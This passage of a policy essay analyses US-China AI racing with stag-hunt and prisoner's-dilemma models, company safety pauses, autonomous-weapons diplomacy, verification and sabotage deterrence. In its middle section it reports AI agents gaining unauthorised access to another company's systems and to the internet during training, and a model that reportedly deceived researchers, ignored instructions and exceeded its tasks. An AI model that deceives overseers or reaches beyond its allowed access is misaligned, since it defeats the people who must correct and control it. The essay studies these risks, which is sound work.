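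The case for racing requires a sudden leap that gives one state an extreme advantage, because rivals could keep up or interfere if AI improved gradually. The new system would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a weaker rival could still threaten to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build such a powerful system would be extremely dangerous for the state that did it, even if it won the race.

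China or Russia would see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres, perhaps with cyber weapons or a strike that it hoped to keep limited. The United States could avoid this in three ways, but each undermines the case for racing:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence can do. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
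- It might keep the project secret. That is unlikely with such large data centres, and Soviet spies learned key information from the original Manhattan Project.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But then they would be close behind, and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

Even if no war broke out, the winner would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that it is both more harmful and more likely if the assumptions behind the race are true. An AI that can defeat a great power's armed forces can also defeat its owner's, and a sudden leap in capability would leave engineers little time to develop new ways of controlling it.

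Even if the system were perfectly controllable, whoever ran it, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. An American victory could therefore end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If c is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10c on average, and racing is worth 2c + (1 − c). Holding back is better when c is above 1/9, so a government would need to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

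This result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. People who expect an American superintelligence to be safe would set it much higher. At 9, a government would need to be 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back, and at 9.9 about 91 percent. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence is enough. Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how good it would be to win.

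Katzke and Futerman also explain how a rational government could end up racing. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It would then go ahead. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5 percent, it would hold back. Misjudging a rival could therefore lead a government to race, as the mistaken belief in a missile gap helped to do.

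Their criticism applies only to people who accept both assumptions. A government might expect AI to bring an advantage that is large but far from decisive. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Leaders may also know less than the argument requires. A president who thinks of AI mainly as an economic prize could approve a race without considering loss of control.

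### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that superintelligence would be decisive. A race could end with the United States losing, with a war, or with AI out of human control. The familiar argument for racing covers only the first of these risks, and racing doesn't remove even that one, since at most one country can win.

Nobody can count AI capability the way analysts count missiles, so two governments might both expect to win a war against each other, which could lead to one starting. A nuclear power might also fire sooner in a crisis if it feared that AI could locate its submarines and mobile launchers, even if the fear were groundless. Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a state would deliberately attack a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction,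 and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking another nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. That could change if one of them saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

The same disbelief would make loss of control more likely, because a government that considers superintelligence a fantasy has no reason to spend money on controlling it, just as it has no reason to bomb a data centre over it.

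Rendall and colleagues also question whether China is racing to superintelligence. It doesn't appear to talk or act that way in public, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States has also loosened some limits on selling advanced chips to China. This weakens the second premise of the arms-race reply, that rivals are fielding the system or that the state believes they are. But the belief alone is enough to satisfy the premise, and many American officials hold it. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, said in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that both countries see AI as one of their most important areas of strategic competition. Such competition can be intense without being a race to superintelligence, though China might join one if it came to believe what Americans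 say about it.

### The argument for a lead

Some people who take loss of control seriously still want the United States to stay well ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the country give up part of it to get safety right. A country level with its rival couldn't risk the delay. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this point, since the leader takes more precautions when it is further ahead. Aschenbrenner also hoped that the United States could use its position to negotiate an international safety regime.

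Rendall and colleagues reply that for this plan to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a war, and then persuade or force China to accept its terms. It would also have to want a safety regime, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. An American monopoly might help a dictator at home as well.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated, because a slightly better model doesn't automatically bring military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and skilled people. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

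A lead in AI makes the world safer only if whoever holds it uses it to do safety work, and doing that work shrinks the lead. A government that wants the largest possible lead will therefore always have a reason to postpone it.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems during a test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it checked its safeguards on smaller training jobs, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company said its new safeguards had come at "great cost", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

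In September a model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it used AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now trains these models without internet access and plans to keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards.

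OpenAI also gave up a nearly finished product in late September, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not followed instructions in internal tests, had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation and at telling users what work it had done.

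These decisions are good evidence for the non-deployment claim. OpenAI was competing fiercely with Anthropic but still withheld a model it had reason to distrust. It had selfish reasons for this, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its authority.

But the restraint was brief. The two pauses total about 25 days, a small part of the six-to-twelve-month lead Emil Michael thought the United States had over China. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that this is the company's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI increased monitoring and tightened its filters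 in response to the higher risk ratings. It may also have fixed the earlier version's faults, but outsiders can't easily check.

OpenAI also knew about the faults in GPT-6.1 because the model had misbehaved in tests, so the cancellation is weak evidence of what a company would do with a model whose faults stayed hidden.

### Anthropic's pledge and Amodei's essay

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This comes very close to the arms-race reply, because the company's caution now depends explicitly on its rivals. Anthropic gave in to this competitive pressure in the same month that it resisted pressure to drop its limits on military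 use. Dropping the pledge removes one obstacle to deploying a misaligned system, though it isn't the same as deploying one.

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking companies to improve their models more slowly without halting training. Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) describes his three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies, and international cooperation. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he agreed with Amodei.

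Amodei's request for a coordinated slowdown is consistent with what his company did in February, because in a stag hunt, a player who won't hold back alone may gladly hold back with others. But agreeing with an essay doesn't commit a company to anything, and both companies had investors to impress. By mid-November OpenAI was comparing its newest model with Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to a model that Anthropic had released in September. Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast, so new releases don't prove that the companies ignored his proposal, but they make it hard to tell whether anyone slowed down.

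He also thought the United States should slow down only as far as it could without letting China catch up, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). NDTV reports that he wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", partly by denying China advanced chips. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that even this conceded too much.

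### Trump's refusal

President Trump rejected the idea within hours. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead. The next day he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and said only China was happy about it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. At the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

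Trump's words fit the arms-race reply, since he gave competition with China as his reason. But he also said that the critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". A leader who believes this doesn't think he is accepting a grave risk to keep up with a rival. Trump may therefore be a better example of the optimist whose estimate decides the outcome. The two explanations are hard to separate, because someone who badly wants to win has a motive to believe that winning is safe. If he is an optimist, clear evidence of danger could change his mind, whereas a leader who had already accepted the danger would need to be less afraid of China before he changed course.

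Congress was divided, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged a major safety law unlikely before a serious incident. Governments have usually waited for an incident before regulating dangerous technology, including aircraft, but this is a poor plan when the disaster may be irreversible.

China's government also objected, but to a different part of the essay. Its foreign ministry called for cooperation and rejected attempts to hold back Chinese technology. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media described the proposal as an American containment strategy and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Amodei's plan would have slowed American companies only as far as they could while staying ahead, so Beijing's reaction isn't good evidence that China would refuse a slowdown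 that bound both countries equally.

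## Agreements to hold back together

The last premise of the arms-race argument is that no trusted agreement restrains the rival. Beijing might accept a slowdown that bound both countries equally, but each government would need reason to believe the other was complying.

An agreement can make a state less afraid that its rival will deploy, or it can penalize the state for deploying. Reassurance is enough in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties. In the two-state game, a government in a prisoner's dilemma gained 5 by deploying alone, so the average penalty for cheating would have to exceed 5. If inspectors would catch a cheat 90 percent of the time, a penalty of 6 is enough, but if they would catch it only 10 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 50.

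The penalty for cheating may be that the rival deploys too. If the results in the game repeat every year, a state that cheats gains 5 in each year that its cheating stays hidden and loses 20 in each year after its rival finds out and responds. Over ten years, the state comes out ahead only if it can hide its cheating for more than eight. That is a long time, although Moscow denied its biological weapons programme for longer. The penalty also would not deter a government that plans a surprise attack, since it expects to win before its rival can respond.

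### Checking a promise about software

Arms control inspectors have mostly measured physical things. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by detecting neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers can partly reconstruct what happens inside a model, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

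A treaty could require a person to approve every drone attack, but an army could remove that step with an overnight software update after the inspectors had left. Even if the inspectors could read the code, they couldn't be sure that the army would use the same code in a war.

Even after ten years of keeping an agreement to limit software, a state could break it overnight, with almost no warning to its rival. By contrast, a country that wants 10,000 more missiles than a treaty allows needs years to build them, which gives its rival time to notice and respond.

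One answer is to limit the hardware that the software needs. A software update can't make a drone choose its own targets if its onboard computer is too weak to recognise them. But a computer powerful enough to recognise targets also runs terminal guidance for targets that a pilot has picked, and an army facing heavy jamming won't give up that guidance.

Some other limits are easier to check, although each leaves room for cheating:

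| Limit | What outsiders could check | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Aircraft, ships, launchers and large factories | Hide small drones in ordinary buildings |
| Types of target | Wreckage, video and casualties after attacks | Change the target profile and call the result an error |
| Places of use | Whether weapons enter a closed area | Claim that an operator was steering them |
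| Records of human approval | Whether each known attack has a matching record | Leave attacks out, or approve them without looking |

Counting works well for uncrewed warships and badly for small drones, which Ukraine made by the million in 2024. A limit on where weapons can operate is easiest to check when it covers every uncrewed boat in a strait, because then nobody has to work out whether a particular boat was autonomous. But it also keeps out boats that a sailor steers by remote control. Most limits that inspectors can check from outside are not based on a weapon's software, so they also restrict harmless weapons along with dangerous ones.

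Records of approval come closest to checking human control itself. After each attack, the army would store the operator's identity, the time and the sensor data, and publish a digital fingerprint of the file. This is a short code computed from the file's contents. It doesn't reveal them, but any change to the file would produce a different code. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme of this kind in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). If an army left 5 percent of its attacks out of the records, investigators who asked about 60 attacks chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing record.

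Investigators can only ask about attacks they know of, and an army would hide the ones with the fewest witnesses. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how involved people were in a particular attack. Even a complete record could prove that an officer approved an attack without showing that the officer had checked anything. Officers reportedly approved Lavender's names after 20 seconds.

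### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and they hold a review conference every five years. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

An expert group preparing a text for the 2026 conference ended its talks in Geneva on 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text affirmed that states need human control and judgment to comply with international law. But after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, the final version dropped all mention of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A treaty would need traceability in particular for states to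 check each other's records.

Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it start negotiations on rules to limit machines that can kill without human control. The conference's Swiss chair suggested two years to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding text.

KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Its later objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'*. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had acted in bad faith while the Americans looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

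The conference reached an agreement on 21 November. According to Anews, it gives a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the others settled for "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The experts also work by consensus, so the states that refused binding rules in November can refuse them again in 2028.

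About 100 states supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were the main opponents. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 lists both as opponents of a binding law. The accounts may differ because Britain, Germany and France proposed talks on an instrument whose legal status would stay open, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times as *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

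### The vote in New York

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, decides by majority vote. On 29 October 2026, it approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. According to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the abstainers. The committee passed a similar resolution by 156 votes to 5 in November 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

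The resolution is not binding, and most of the 163 states that voted for it could not field an advanced autonomous weapon soon. The arms-race argument requires only that a few capable states go ahead with developing such weapons, and none of the three largest military powers voted for the resolution.

China's position is the hardest to interpret. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls it a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". She told AFP that China favours a binding instrument once conditions are right, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. In Geneva, China expressed support for a new protocol or at least openness to one. It could do so at little risk while Russia and the United States were blocking the protocol, so we can't tell whether it would sign.

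### Why the opponents refuse

The United States explained why it prefers non-binding rules to a treaty in a working paper of 4 November, which Newsweek described in an article relayed by Vesti. The United States argues that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, and that nobody has shown that these weapons are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. It adds that well-designed autonomy may even reduce the danger to civilians. In its view, states can adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as the technology changes, while a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the states that ratified it.

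The law of war covers attacks on civilians, but not every danger in the arms-race argument. Two navies could obey it, fire only at each other's uncrewed boats, and still end up in a war that neither government chose. The argument about precision is better, since some autonomous weapons probably will hit the right target more often. But it counts against a ban on all autonomous weapons, and the Red Cross doesn't want one. It would prohibit those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the rest.

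American officials and advisers have worried for years about rules that only some countries follow. In 2021 a US commission led by Eric Schmidt feared that China and Russia would not be "constrained by the same rigorous testing and ethical code" as the US military, as quoted in Gizmodo's *U.S. Opposes Autonomous Weapons Ban, Cites 'What About China' Argument*. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised the State Department's position as a fear that a treaty would disadvantage the countries that complied with it. This is the arms-race argument applied to treaties. In the two-state game, a promise that binds only one side does not change the other side's choice, and it exposes the first side to the loss from falling behind.

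States can guard against a treaty that binds the United States but not its rivals, which is a reasonable fear, by writing one that takes effect only after particular countries have ratified it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them never have. Such a clause protects a careful state from being the only one bound, but it also lets any of the named countries block the treaty by refusing to ratify it.

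The United States also objects in principle to international control. It voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025. The American delegation said the 2025 text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A government that objects to such rules in principle might refuse them even if it trusted its rival completely.

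Russia did not publicly explain its position before the November conference. It is using drones every day in Ukraine and has an obvious interest in avoiding limits, but that is an inference about its motives.

### Leaving the consensus rule behind

In 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus to ban blinding lasers, which no army had yet come to depend on. Landmines were harder to ban because armies already used them widely, so a group of frustrated countries negotiated the 1997 Ottawa Convention outside the UN process. Some observers and former officers now recommend the same route for autonomous weapons.

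The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention, but WGCU notes that over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty can therefore influence a country that stays out, perhaps because allies refuse to work with a banned weapon or manufacturers stop making it. Either would make the weapon harder to deploy, even without inspections.

The effect may not last when the threat grows. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the Ottawa Convention since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, citing the danger from Russia. Russia had never joined, as all five knew when they signed, so they left because they had grown more afraid of being without mines.

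### Nuclear weapons and the US-China talks

The United States and China have agreed on one narrow point, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Their statement did not provide for inspections, which would be hard to design.

Both governments probably wanted to keep that control anyway. A president gains little from software that can start a nuclear war without permission, so mutual restraint is stable even if neither side trusts the other much. The statement may still have helped, since a government unsure of its rival's plans might otherwise automate some of its own forces as a precaution. But it covers only the final decision, so a leader could comply with it while deciding in six minutes, using a warning that AI produced and options that AI ranked.

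The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept a similar demand from the UN. In December 2025, the General Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted no. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons, so at least those three objected to something other than the principle.

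After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two presidents met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in November, during the Geneva conference. The United States said there that they had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3. The discussion committed neither country to anything, and the United States declined to support a binding treaty that same week.

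An incident channel could still be useful, because it doesn't require either side to reveal its software. If an uncrewed boat fires by mistake, its government can tell the other side before that side retaliates. This works only if there is time to call, and there wouldn't be if the two sides exchanged fire ten times in 20 seconds. The other government also has to believe the explanation. After its stray missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, India blamed human error and dismissed three officers. Fujimoto and Benz warn that a state may be unable to explain convincingly why an AI model failed, or to promise that it won't happen again.

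### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to restrain a rival without its agreement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. Because every state expects this response, all should be deterred from trying.

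Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) makes deploying less attractive, as a treaty with penalties would, and it doesn't depend on trust. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like it already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage.

The main objection is that states may not know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas an AI project that is about to produce superintelligence may look much like one that is building a better chatbot. Jason Ross Arnold makes this argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Suppose that in any given year there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to a decisive system, and that intelligence services notice 80 percent of the real cases and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Real alarms would occur in 4 percent of years and false ones in 9.5 percent,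 so about 70 percent of alarms would be false. A government that acted on every alarm would usually attack a harmless project, possibly one belonging to a nuclear power, but a government that waited for certainty could act too late.

Covert sabotage makes false alarms less dangerous, since a failed training run wastes money but doesn't kill anyone. But sabotage doesn't deter a victim who mistakes it for an ordinary fault, and it may lead to retaliation if the victim can trace it.

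MAIM also does nothing about most of the weapons now in use. Corrupting a single training run can't stop a rival country from installing targeting software on two million drones.

### What researchers might build

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in solving the verification problem. They concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime. These reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without agreed limits. For example, two navies could tell each other where their uncrewed boats patrol, even if neither would agree to give them up.

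For later agreements, they propose research on which parts of a military AI system, such as code, training data or logs, states could show each other without giving away secrets. They also suggest safeguards that an owner can't secretly remove, which would directly address the overnight update. A drone might run only software that inspectors from both sides had signed. No army has accepted anything like this, and one that did would have to trust that the inspectors' keys could not be used to disable its drones in a war.

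Fujimoto and Benz's most concrete proposal is to monitor the computing power that armed forces use for AI. Chips and electricity are physical, so inspectors could measure them as they once measured neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally, but they present this as an untested hypothesis. It seems more plausible for a large model that plans campaigns than for a drone, which needs only a small chip to pick out a tank.

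Fujimoto and Benz compare limiting military AI with the ban on biological weapons, which still has no formal system of inspection after decades of negotiation. Laboratories use the same equipment for vaccines and weapons, and much of it is privately owned. Software is even harder to inspect, because anyone can copy it in seconds. But Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that rivals have a shared interest in keeping people in charge, since each might prefer to face an enemy's officers than an enemy's machines. The United States was safer in 1983, for example, because the Soviet Union had left the judgment to an officer, Stanislav Petrov, who correctly dismissed a computer report of five incoming American missiles as a false alarm.
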